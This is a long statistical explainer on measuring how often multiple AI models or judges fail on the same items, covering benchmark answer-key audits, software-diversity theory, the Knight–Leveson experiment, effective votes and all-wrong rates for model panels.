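| Test | Questions all models failed, June 2026 | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
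| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0 |
| GPQA, options removed | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124, judged ambiguous |

Chen tried to prevent grading faults in the programming result by keeping only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct program. This check was not enough, because some problems have several correct outputs, and a grader that looks for one particular output will accept the known program and reject other correct ones. With checkers that allowed for multiple correct outputs, every problem was solved by at least one model.

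Most of the ten GPQA questions couldn't be answered without their options. For each of the 54 questions that could, a majority of five AI judges accepted at least one model's answer. If all five judges had to accept an answer, there would be four questions that no model answered correctly, so this result depends partly on how strict the grading is.

The grading faults on MATH-500 affected many more than the 17 questions. The best model's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 98.8%, a gain of about 50 questions out of 330. At least 33 of those must be questions that some models had already passed, so the June figures for pairwise correlation were wrong too.

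None of Chen's statistical checks could have found the fault, because they all used the same grades. The growing gap didn't help either, because a bad answer key causes every model to be graded wrong however large the pool is, while questions that all the models really get wrong become rarer as the pool grows. In the example with 5% error rates and 2% bad keys, 89% of joint errors are false with two independent models and more than 99% with three.

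The audit doesn't prove that shared blind spots are absent. With no failures in 330 questions, the all-wrong rate could still be as high as 0.9%, and with none in 54, it could be as high as 5.4%. The audit also doesn't affect Chen's proof that pairwise figures don't determine the all-wrong rate, since the proof doesn't rely on the data.

### Reading every joint failure

Reading Chen's 17 questions would have taken about an afternoon. Joint failures are usually few, and a study's conclusion may depend entirely on them, so a team should read them all before reporting a correlation.

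Statistical screening can't replace this. Stanford AI Lab flags suspicious questions by looking for unusual patterns, such as strong models failing a question that weak ones pass. On the benchmark where this method worked best, experts confirmed faults in 84% of the 50 questions it ranked as most suspicious. But if every model fails a question, its results don't vary, so their correlation with anything else is undefined.

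The review could go like this:

1. Write down in advance what counts as a fault, such as a wrong key, a second correct answer, a rejected format, a truncated response or a question that lacks necessary information.
2. Collect all the joint failures and mix in a random sample of other items.
3. Ask two reviewers to answer each item without seeing the key or the models' answers.
4. Compare their answers with the key. Then ask them to regrade the models' responses, with the models' names and original grades hidden.
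5. Correct the faulty items and regrade every model on them. Label an item doubtful if the reviewers can't agree.
6. Report the results as originally graded, with doubtful items counted as failures, and with doubtful items left out.

The reviewers need to work blind because agreement between models is persuasive. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (Ding, 2026) describes a GPQA question with the key B that four models all answered D. Such unanimity is a good reason to check the key. Of the seven questions on which Bradley found near-unanimous "wrong" answers, six were flawed. But the seventh is the kind of shared error the study is meant to detect, and a reviewer who treats agreement as proof of a bad key would delete it.

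AI reviewers have a similar weakness, because a reviewer that shares the tested models' misconceptions could reject a correct key for the same reason those models answered wrongly. Stanford AI Lab asked OpenAI's o1 model to review 100 GSM8K questions, and 98% of the faults it reported were real. But nearly all were grading faults, which are easy to recognise by comparing the response with the key.

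Suppose the team reviews the 22 joint failures expected from the example with 5% error rates. It finds 16 clear faults, four doubtful items and two real joint errors:

| Treatment | Joint errors | Rate | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As graded | 22 of 1,000 | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Faults corrected, doubtful items counted as failures | 6 of 1,000 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Faults corrected, doubtful items left out | 2 of 996 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

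An operator with a 2% budget can accept this pair however the four doubtful items are resolved. With a 1% budget, the decision depends on those items, so the team should resolve them or test more items.

Step 2 includes a random sample because reviewing only the joint failures would miss any joint errors that a lenient grader or a wrong key had marked as correct, so it could only lower the joint error rate. The sample gives only limited protection. If the team checks 200 of the other 978 items and finds no hidden joint errors, the upper limit on their rate is still 1.5%, or about 15 of the 978 items.

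A truncated answer should count as a failure if the real system has the same token limit as the test, because its users will get the truncated answer too. If the test cut responses off at 2,000 tokens and the real system allows 16,000, the failure is a fault of the test.

### Why hard items cause joint failures

Even with perfect grading, models can fail together more often than the product rule predicts simply because some items are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for separately written computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

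Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task, and let $\theta_i$ be the share of them that fail on input $i$. Now draw two programs at random, independently of each other:

1. Both fail on input $i$ with probability $\theta_i \times \theta_i = \theta_i^2$.
2. Averaged over inputs, the joint failure rate is the mean of $\theta^2$.
3. Each program fails at the average rate, the mean of $\theta$, so the product rule predicts the square of that mean.
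4. The mean of a square minus the square of the mean is the variance. Therefore

$$\text{joint failure rate} = (\text{mean of }\theta)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The excess over the product rule is the variance of difficulty, so it is zero only if every input is equally hard. The algebra is the same as for repeated runs of a model, except that chance now determines which program someone writes instead of which answer a model gives.

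Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the result with two coins that do not influence each other. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is chosen at random and both coins are tossed under it, each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of trials instead of 25%.

The effect can be much larger. Suppose 900 of 1,000 items are easy, with a 1% failure rate, and 100 are hard, with a 40% failure rate. Each model's overall error rate is 4.9%, and the product rule predicts 2.4 joint errors. But two models that fail independently on every item will share about 16 errors on the hard items alone, which gives a phi of 0.29.

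Independence is no safer to assume when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes at most one program in ten to fail. The average failure rate is 0.02%. Two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as the product rule predicts, even though phi is only about 0.03. Getting a majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

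This result applies to the average over many random pairs. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs. An operator therefore can't use the result to determine whether one chosen pair shares errors.

### When the excess can be negative

The derivation assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed them to come from two different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty for each input. Both programs then fail on input $i$ with probability $\theta_{A,i}\,\theta_{B,i}$, and averaging gives

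$$\text{joint failure rate} = p_A p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose inputs come in two equally common types. Programs written with method A fail on 9% of the first type and 1% of the second, and programs written with method B have the reverse rates. Each method has a 5% failure rate overall, but a pair with one program from each method fails together on only 0.09% of inputs, compared with 0.25% under the product rule.

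So pairs can do better than independence if what is hard for one method is easy for the other. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, calls this *forced diversity* and describes the gain as theoretically possible. However, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers a non-negative covariance more likely, and adds that Eckhardt and Lee's result is then the worst case.

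That limit holds because $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ can't be negative, so $\theta_A\theta_B$ is never more than the average of $\theta_A^2$ and $\theta_B^2$. A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. It can still fail together more often than the better of those two pairs, so if method A is far more reliable, adding a program from method B for diversity could be a mistake.

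### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is the 1986 experiment that Ron and colleagues repeated with AI coding agents. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write the missile-launch program from the same specification. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other.

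Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared the version's 241 outputs with those of a separate "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 126. Eight versions failed together on two of those 1,255 inputs.

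A fault in the gold program almost certainly did not cause this, although bad keys did in Chen's study. At least 19 of the 27 versions agreed with the gold program on every input, so it could have been wrong only where all of those versions were wrong in the same way.

The excess varied widely between pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. The product rule predicts 0.3 shared failures for that pair. Versions 6 and 22 shared 15 failures, not far from the predicted 11.

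Similar faults didn't always cause joint failures. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds numbers. The mistake caused 71 to 206 failures in each affected version, but only eight inputs made more than one version fail because of it. Conversely, Knight and Leveson later reported that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs.

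Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the students had followed no proper development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also claimed that their own experiments, with stricter methods, had produced different results.

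Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, so it was hard to blame poor quality for the joint failures. More importantly, the UCLA experiments had counted identical faults rather than joint failures, so they hadn't tested independence. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics tested independence with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected it.

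Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence. The critics' broader suggestion that a stricter development process would reduce shared failures might still be true, but Knight and Leveson pointed out that nobody had compared development processes in a controlled experiment.

One disagreement was over what counts as a failure of a voting system. The critics counted a failure only if the wrong outputs matched, while Knight and Leveson counted any input on which a majority of versions failed. The right definition depends on what happens when the system can't reach a decision. A shop's chatbot can pass the query to a person, but an aircraft's flight controls may not have that option.

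Independence is even harder to establish for extremely reliable programs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at that level of reliability. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 inputs, the product rule predicts one joint failure in ten billion. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is no higher would take about 30 billion tests without a joint failure.

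Knight and Leveson's test rejects independence but doesn't show why the versions failed together. They suggested that some parts of the problem might be harder than others, which is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Alternatively, some programmers may have shared particular misconceptions.

### Separating difficulty from sharing specific to a pair

Suppose that, of the 1,000 items, models A and B each miss nine of the 900 easy ones and 40 of the 100 hard ones, and that they share 24 errors, all on hard items. Phi is 0.46. The product rule predicts 2.4 shared errors, and difficulty accounts for nearly 14 more, which leaves about eight that seem specific to this pair.

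The simplest way to test those eight is with a permutation test within levels of difficulty, or *strata*. The team shuffles B's results separately within the easy items and within the hard ones, so B keeps its nine easy errors and 40 hard errors. The shuffled tables average about 16 joint errors, and only about one in a thousand has 24 or more. Difficulty alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, provided that the strata are right. If the hard group contains both moderately hard and nearly impossible items, shuffling mixes them together and the test doesn't remove all of the effect of difficulty.

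A second method avoids strata by preserving totals. It needs a table with a row for each model and a column for each item:

1. Find two models and two items such that the first model is wrong only on the first item and the second model only on the second.
2. Swap those results, so that each model is now wrong on the other item.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, then count the joint errors of A and B.
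4. Produce many such tables and compare their counts with the real one.

Every swap preserves the number of errors each model makes and the number of models that fail each item. The random tables therefore have the same hard items and weak models as the real one, but without any additional tendency for A and B to fail the same items.

This method can't be used on two models alone. If both fail an item, they both fail it in every random table, so the joint count never changes. In a larger pool, the total across all pairs is also fixed, because an item that $k$ models fail always contributes $k(k-1)/2$ joint errors. In Knight and Leveson's data, that total is 4,550, compared with 128 under the product rule, and it would be 4,550 in every random table too. The method could therefore show that versions 8 and 20 share unusually many failures, but not that the 27 versions as a group do.

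*Item-response models*, which come from educational testing, estimate a difficulty $d_i$ for each item and a skill $s_A$ for each model. In the simplest version,

$$\text{probability that A fails item } i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_i - s_A)}}$$

The expected number of joint errors is the sum, over all items, of A's predicted probability of failing the item times B's. If each model has a 40% chance of failing an item, that item adds 0.16 to the total. This method measures difficulty more finely than strata do, but it assumes that all models find the same items hard. If A and B are both bad at geometry and most other models aren't, their shared geometry errors will look specific to the pair.

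| Method | What it removes | What can still look like pair-specific sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling within strata | Differences in difficulty between strata | Differences in difficulty within a stratum |
| Tables with fixed totals | Each model's error count and each item's failure count | Weaknesses common to a few models, such as a family |
| Simple item-response model | One scale of difficulty and one of skill | Topics that are hard for only some models |

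Matching wrong answers need their own adjustment, because models may favour certain options. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. On questions that both models in a pair missed, Ding shuffled the wrong answers while preserving how often each model chose each letter:

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both missed | Same wrong answer | Expected from shuffling | p-value |
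|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

This rules out a shared bias toward one option letter, such as C, as the whole explanation. It doesn't rule out questions with one especially tempting wrong option, because the shuffling moves answers between questions, and it doesn't rule out bad keys. All four models missed six of the 46 questions, including the one with the doubtful key. With so few shared errors, a handful of flawed questions could affect the result a lot.

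### Where the difficulty estimates come from

All three methods can go wrong if the models under test are also used to judge which items are hard. Suppose A and B learned the same false claim from the same website, and both fail the ten items that depend on it. In a pool of four models that includes A and B, at least half fail those items, so the items look hard. Adjusting for difficulty then removes some of the sharing the study was meant to find.

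The remedy is to estimate difficulty from other data. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) studies repeated answers from one model. To calculate how often runs should agree on a wrong answer by chance, it uses runs other than the one being tested to estimate how often the model gives each wrong answer. For a pair of models, the equivalent is to estimate difficulty from the failure rates of other models. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes item-by-item answers and solve rates for many models, which could provide such estimates.

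A few outside models aren't enough to sort items by difficulty. If an item has a 40% failure rate, five models will all pass it about 8% of the time, and it will be put in the easy group. Mistakes like this leave the comparison only partly adjusted for difficulty, which makes the two models look more alike than they are.

If the outside models learned from much the same text as A and B, a misconception common to all of them will count as difficulty, however many outside models are used. Estimating difficulty from human failure rates avoids this, but some items are easy for people and hard for every language model, and errors that A and B share on those items will then count as specific to the pair. The outside-model baseline measures how much more alike A and B are than other models, while the human baseline measures how much they share beyond what people find hard. Researchers should report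 which baseline they used.

### Whether to remove difficulty at all

Some researchers adjust for difficulty, as Kohli's study of nine judges does, and this makes sense if the question is why two models fail together. Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that programs that share only the task will usually have a positive phi, so a raw phi of 0.29 is no evidence that two models copied each other or learned from the same data.

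When the goal is to predict system failures, errors that models share because a question is hard still count, since the customer gets a wrong answer either way. Knight and Leveson took this view in their analysis, where it matters operationally that programs fail on the same input, whatever the reason. A team should, however, remove bad answer keys regardless of its purpose, because they produce failures that no customer would experience.

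The two approaches measure different things, and an operator may need both. In the example with 24 joint errors in 1,000 items, the joint error rate is 2.4%, which exceeds a 2% budget. An operator who counted only the eight errors that difficulty doesn't explain would get a rate of 0.8% and wrongly pass the pair.

But the adjusted figure helps the operator decide whether replacing B would solve the problem. A replacement with the same error rates on easy and hard items, but whose errors were otherwise independent of A's, would still share about 16 errors with A. The joint error rate would fall to 1.6%, which is within the budget. If the budget were 1%, that replacement wouldn't be enough, and the operator would need a model that makes fewer errors on the hard items or finds different items hard.

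## Measuring a pool of more than two models

An operator who can't find a good enough replacement for model B could instead add one or more models to the pool. A pool of nine models has 36 pairs, so people usually summarise a pool with one figure, the *effective number of votes*. This is the number of independent models whose average would vary as much as the average of the correlated pool.

### The effective number of votes

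The figure follows from the variance formula for voting panels. Suppose $k$ models have the same error rate $p$, and their phi averages $\bar\phi$ across pairs:

1. The share of wrong votes on an item has variance $\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\,[1+(k-1)\bar\phi]$.
2. For $n$ independent models with the same error rate, the variance would be $\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$.
3. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives

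$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The denominator is again the design effect, with models in a panel in place of questions about the same passage. If the mean phi is 0.22, three models are equivalent to 2.1 independent votes, nine to 3.3 and a hundred to 4.4. The figure stays below $1/\bar\phi$, which is about 4.5 here, however many models are added.

Many people read the effective number of votes as a measure of how accurate a majority vote will be, but it can't tell them that, because the variance doesn't fix how often the majority is wrong. Take three models with 10% error rates and a phi of 0.22 for every pair, so that each pair fails together on 3% of items. Adding up the three pairs' joint error rates counts an item once if exactly two models fail and three times if all three do. Therefore

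$$\text{majority error rate} = 3 \times \text{joint error rate} - 2 \times \text{all-wrong rate}$$

| How the failures coincide | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The three never fail together | 0% | 9.0% |
| Hidden normal scores, latent correlation 0.46 | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| All fail on 2.4% of items, other errors are independent | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Every joint error involves all three | 3.0% | 3.0% |

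Each of these panels has 2.1 effective votes, but the majority's error rate varies threefold. It is lowest when the failures are concentrated on the same few items, because an item that all three models miss counts as a shared error for all three pairs but adds only one wrong answer to the panel's total.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli tested a panel of nine judges whose pairwise phi averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. The formula converts that average to 2.18 effective votes, but it treats the judges as interchangeable. Kohli therefore also divided nine by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table, which measures how strongly the judges vary together. This method doesn't need that assumption, and it gave 2.16 effective votes.

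The main dataset, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI asks the same of different sentences, AlphaNLI asks which of two hypotheses better explains some observations, and RewardBench asks which of two chatbot answers is better. Kohli used 1,000 items from each:

| Dataset | Mean phi | Effective votes (95% interval) | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
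|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 (2.07–2.31) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 (2.21–2.51) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 (2.32–2.69) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 (1.83–2.20) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

RewardBench has the fewest effective votes and the highest panel accuracy, which is a good reminder that the two measure different things.

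The last column comes from a simulation. Each item in the three language-inference datasets has labels from 100 people, and the most common label is the answer key. Kohli sorted the items into three equal groups by how much the people disagreed, and estimated how often each judge gives each answer within each group. The simulation drew the nine votes independently at those rates, 10,000 times per item. On MNLI, the real panel fell 22.0 percentage points short of the simulated one (95% interval 19.5 to 24.1).

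Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Other ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even when they could use the answer key to set the judges' weights. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the shortfall on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

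To test whether difficulty explains the correlation, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors within the three groups. The shuffled data had a mean phi of 0.060, and none of 10,000 shuffles came near 0.391. So three levels of human disagreement account for only a small part of the correlation.

This result is narrower than a finding that difficulty doesn't explain the shortfall. Three difficulty groups are coarse, and splitting the MNLI items into ten groups instead raised the share of the shortfall that difficulty explains from 6.8% to 13.5%. The analysis also counts items that are easy for people but hard for language models as sharing between judges, though they could equally count as difficulty.

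The answer key may also be unreliable. Of the 51 items that all nine judges missed, 36 came from the group with the most human disagreement, and on 22 of them fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. Some of these failures are probably disagreements over ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity doesn't explain all the shared errors, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes (a mean phi of about 0.30).

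Kohli concludes that no panel of current models can exceed about 2.6 effective votes, which is 1/0.391. This holds only if new members are as correlated with the panel as the existing ones, which can't be established from nine judges. A low number of effective votes also doesn't mean that the best judge will match the panel. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models check product descriptions with three prompts each. These 21 judges had a mean error correlation of 0.36, or about 2.6 effective votes, much like Kohli's panels. Their majority vote scored 95.0%, and no single judge did better.

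The comparison slightly favors the vote, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted the reference label for 88.9% of the products on the grounds that the majority agreed with it. An expert later overturned 12 of 400 such labels. Still, a panel with about two and a half effective votes can evidently beat its best member on one task and lose to it on another.

### The all-wrong rate

Chen gives a small example that shows how little pairwise figures say about a whole pool. Three models, A, B and C, are each wrong on half of all items. Here are two ways their errors could fall, each row covering a quarter of the items:

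| Share of items | First pool: who is wrong | Second pool: who is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | nobody | A only |
| 25% | A and B | B only |
| 25% | A and C | C only |
| 25% | B and C | A, B and C |

In both pools, any two models fail together on 25% of items, as the product rule predicts. Every phi and latent correlation is zero, and both pools have three effective votes. But the all-wrong rate is 0% in the first pool and 25% in the second, compared with 12.5% if all three models were fully independent. A majority vote would be wrong on 75% of items in the first pool and 25% in the second.

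Real models are unlikely to produce such a neat pattern, but the example proves that pairwise figures alone don't determine the all-wrong rate. They can only bound it, because three models can't all fail together more often than any two of them do.

The all-wrong rate also limits how much a system could gain by choosing better among its models' answers. Chen points out that a system that returns one of its members' answers can beat the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus the all-wrong rate. On MNLI, Kohli's best judge was wrong on 28.2% of items and all nine were wrong on 5.1%, so a system that picked a correct judge whenever there was one could gain 23.1 points. The majority vote gained 0.2 points. Kohli argues that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from this panel. That may be true of weighting, but at least one judge was right on 95% of the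 items.

The all-wrong rate treats "every model failed" as a single event, so exact Clopper–Pearson limits apply, as they do for two models. In Kohli's data, all nine judges failed 51 of 1,000 items, which gives a 95% interval of 3.8% to 6.7%. The one-sided lower limit is 4.0%, so no method of choosing among these judges' answers is likely to exceed 96% accuracy on similar items. Chen recommends doing this calculation before spending money on a routing system, because it needs only one graded set of items.

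Showing that the rate is low takes more items than many teams have:

| Limit to rule out | Items needed if no all-wrong item appears | Items for about 80% power if the true rate is half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 400 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 20,000 |

The table doesn't include the number of models. Adding models can lower the all-wrong rate, but it doesn't make each item more informative about that rate. The limit applies only to the pool that the team tested, and the rate can rise if the operator later drops a model to save money. Because so few items decide the result, someone has to read them all, as Chen's September 2026 audit of the 67-model results showed.

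### Predicting joint failure from latent correlations

With 1,000 items, a team can't count failures that happen once in 10,000. It can only predict them from a model of how errors coincide, and the usual choice extends the hidden scores behind latent correlation to the whole pool:

1. Find each model's cutoff and each pair's latent correlation, as for two models.
2. Collect these correlations in one table and adjust them if they can't all hold at once. (If A and B correlate at 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more, but separate estimates may not respect this.)
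3. Draw many sets of hidden scores with these correlations, mark an error wherever a score passes its cutoff, and count how many models fail in each set.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, did this for 12 models that judged 8,366 yes/no statements built from a medical question set. The latent correlations averaged 0.55. The simulated pairs match the observed ones by construction, so the real test is how often three or more models fail at once. The simulation closely matched the data there too. However, they fitted and checked the statistical model on the same statements.

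Kohli's averages allow a similar check. An error rate of 32.5% and a phi of 0.391 correspond to a latent correlation of about 0.59. If every pair has that correlation, the hidden-score model predicts that all nine judges will be wrong on 5.0% of items and all nine right on 28%. The observed figures were 5.1% and 29%, close to the predictions even though the calculation uses only two inputs.

The prediction goes badly wrong if someone enters phi where the latent correlation belongs. Using 0.391 instead of 0.59 lowers the predicted all-wrong rate from 5.0% to 1.7%. Phi is smaller than the latent correlation because it already reflects the cutoffs, and the model then applies the cutoffs a second time. The damage grows with accuracy and with the size of the pool. For models with 10% error rates and a phi of 0.22:

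| Pool | All-wrong rate, latent correlation 0.46 | All-wrong rate, phi entered by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 models | 1.3% | 0.47% |
| 9 models | 0.13% | 0.004% |

An early version of Chen's analysis contained this mistake. For the 67 models, it used the phi of 0.53 instead of the latent correlation of 0.78, which cut the predicted all-wrong rate from 2.1% to 0.16% and made the observed rate look 32 times too high. Grading faults affected both correlations, but the 13-fold difference between the predictions comes from the substitution alone.

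Even with the right correlation, the hidden normal score model can fail for large pools. The earlier alternative, in which all the AI models fail on the same 2.4% of items and err independently on the rest, fits the same pairwise data. For three AI models, it predicts an all-wrong rate of 2.5%, about twice the rate predicted from hidden normal scores. For nine, it predicts 2.4%, about 18 times the rate from hidden normal scores. A team that needs the all-wrong rate of a large pool should therefore count it directly wherever it can, and treat any predicted rate as a guess that depends on how errors are assumed to be shared.

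### The error floor of an unlimited panel

The hidden-score model also predicts how much a majority vote could gain from adding models forever. Suppose every pair has latent correlation $\rho$. Each model's hidden score then consists of a part $\sqrt{\rho}\,W$, which all models share, and a part of its own. As the panel grows, the models' own parts cancel out. On any item where the shared part passes the cutoff $c$, more than half of the models will fail, so the majority is wrong whenever $W$ exceeds $c/\sqrt{\rho}$:

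$$\text{error floor} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{c}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ (capital phi, unrelated to the correlation) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. With 10% error rates, $c$ is 1.28. If the latent correlation is 0.46, the floor is 2.9%, so even an unlimited panel removes only about seven in ten of a single model's errors. Mistakenly using the phi correlation instead of the latent one would give a floor of 0.3%. Turkmen and colleagues show that, under this statistical model, no way of combining the answers can get below the floor.

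Li and Hai calculate that, for models with 80% accuracy, a panel of unlimited size would still have between 21% and 90% of a single model's error. The range is wide because the latent correlations they measured between open models from different families ran from about 0.24 to 0.85, excluding the top and bottom 5%.

### Separate correlations for good and bad cases

Li and Hai had 28 models approve or reject a total of 1,557 cases across four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking worked maths solutions, reviewing code and spotting common misconceptions. Each model voted four times on every case.

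They estimated each pair's latent correlation separately on good cases (where the error is to reject) and bad cases (where the error is to approve). Pooling the two can create a spurious correlation. Two judges that approve almost everything make nearly all their errors on bad cases, so their errors coincide even if the judges have nothing else in common. This is Eckhardt and Lee's effect, with bad cases as the hard inputs. Even when the two kinds of case were separated, open models from different families correlated at about 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones.

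Those averages are similar, but individual pairs can differ a lot, and such differences can change how strong the evidence from a vote is. Li and Hai give an example with nine judges that each approve 75% of good cases and 25% of bad ones. If errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that a case is good than approval by eight of the nine, because unanimity is then partly a sign that the judges have all made the same error.

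The test of the hidden-score model used error rates and correlations estimated on the odd-numbered cases to predict how panels of three to nine members would do on the even-numbered ones. Performance was measured at every possible approval threshold by a loss equal to the share of good cases rejected plus a weighted share of bad cases approved.

| Model of the panel | Variation in loss explained (R²) | Typical error in predicted loss |
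|---|---|---|
| Separate correlation for each pair | 0.967 | 0.088 |
| One shared correlation | 0.906 | 0.148 |
| Independent errors | 0.840 | 0.193 |

The independence model's 0.840 is fairly high, even though the model is badly wrong, because much of the variation comes from differences between tasks, thresholds and weights, which any model with the right error rates will partly predict. The typical prediction errors are more informative, and including pairwise correlations cuts them by more than half.

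The practical gain was smaller. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25, with losses multiplied by 100. Choosing the threshold to suit the relative losses from false approvals and false rejections, while still assuming independence, lowered the average to 52.50. Adding the correlations lowered it to 50.77. This further reduction of 1.73 (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33) was less than a fifth of the total improvement. For an operator who has never considered whether false approvals are worse than false rejections, adjusting the threshold is therefore the better first step.

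Good predictions don't mean that each correlation is accurate. In 77% of cases, the correlations estimated for a panel could not all be true at once and had to be adjusted. Some individual estimates had already hit their limits before this adjustment. The test cases also came from the same four benchmarks as the cases used for fitting.

Li and Hai found near-identical repeated votes from judges that answered in one word. When five of the models reasoned before voting on claims, the latent correlation between repeated votes on bad cases fell from 1.00 to 0.80 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.98). This was still far above the 0.38 between different open models that reasoned on the same task, so adding a second model was still better than running the same model again.

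Larger panels of different models brought modest gains, except on maths. Going from three members to 25 reduced the loss from 0.245 to 0.194 on claims, and by about 0.06 each on code and misconceptions. On maths, where many of the smaller models were close to guessing, the loss rose from 0.895 to 0.921.

### Choosing one pair out of many

A team with nine models will look for the pair with the lowest correlation. Suppose the true phi is 0.3 for all 36 pairs, and the team tests 100 items on which each model errs about 30% of the time. Each estimate then has a standard error of about 0.10. The lowest of the 36 estimates will typically fall about two standard errors below the true value, so that pair's estimated phi will be near 0.1 by chance. With 10% error rates, the standard error is 0.15 and the lowest estimate will be near zero.

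The same thing happens with tests against a margin. If every pair sits exactly at the margin, each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing. With 36 independent tests, at least one pair would pass 84% of the time. (Pairs that share a model aren't independent, so the true figure is somewhat lower.)

The cleanest remedy is to choose the pair on one set of items and confirm it on another. On fresh items, the chosen pair's estimate will centre on 0.3 again, because the luck that made it look best doesn't carry over. The confirmation set alone must meet the sample sizes worked out earlier for a single pair. If the pair fails, trying the runner-up on the same confirmation items would start the selection again, so the team should decide beforehand how many pairs it will confirm and divide the 5% error allowance among them.

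If there aren't enough items for two sets, the team can use *simultaneous intervals*, which are wide enough that in 95% of studies all 36 contain their true values. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 36, so each interval extends 3.20 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. In the example, the lowest pair's interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.4, which includes the true 0.3. For a one-sided test against a margin, the correction multiplies the number of items needed for 80% power by about 2.4.

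The correction also changes the rule of three. If a team picks a pair from 36 candidates because it had no shared failures, the upper limit on its joint error rate is about 6.6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. For 300 items, the limit rises from 1% to 2.2%, which exceeds a 2% failure budget.

Bonferroni is slightly too cautious when pairs share models. A bootstrap can allow for this:

1. Resample the items, keeping all nine models' results for an item together.
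2. Recalculate all 36 correlations, and measure how far each has moved from its original value, in standard errors.
3. Record the largest of the 36 movements.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values in place of 3.20.

*Shrinkage* corrects the estimates themselves by pulling each one towards the average of all pairs:

$$\text{shrunk phi} = \bar\phi + w\,(\text{estimated phi} - \bar\phi), \qquad w = 1 - \frac{\text{variance from sampling}}{\text{observed variance between pairs}}$$

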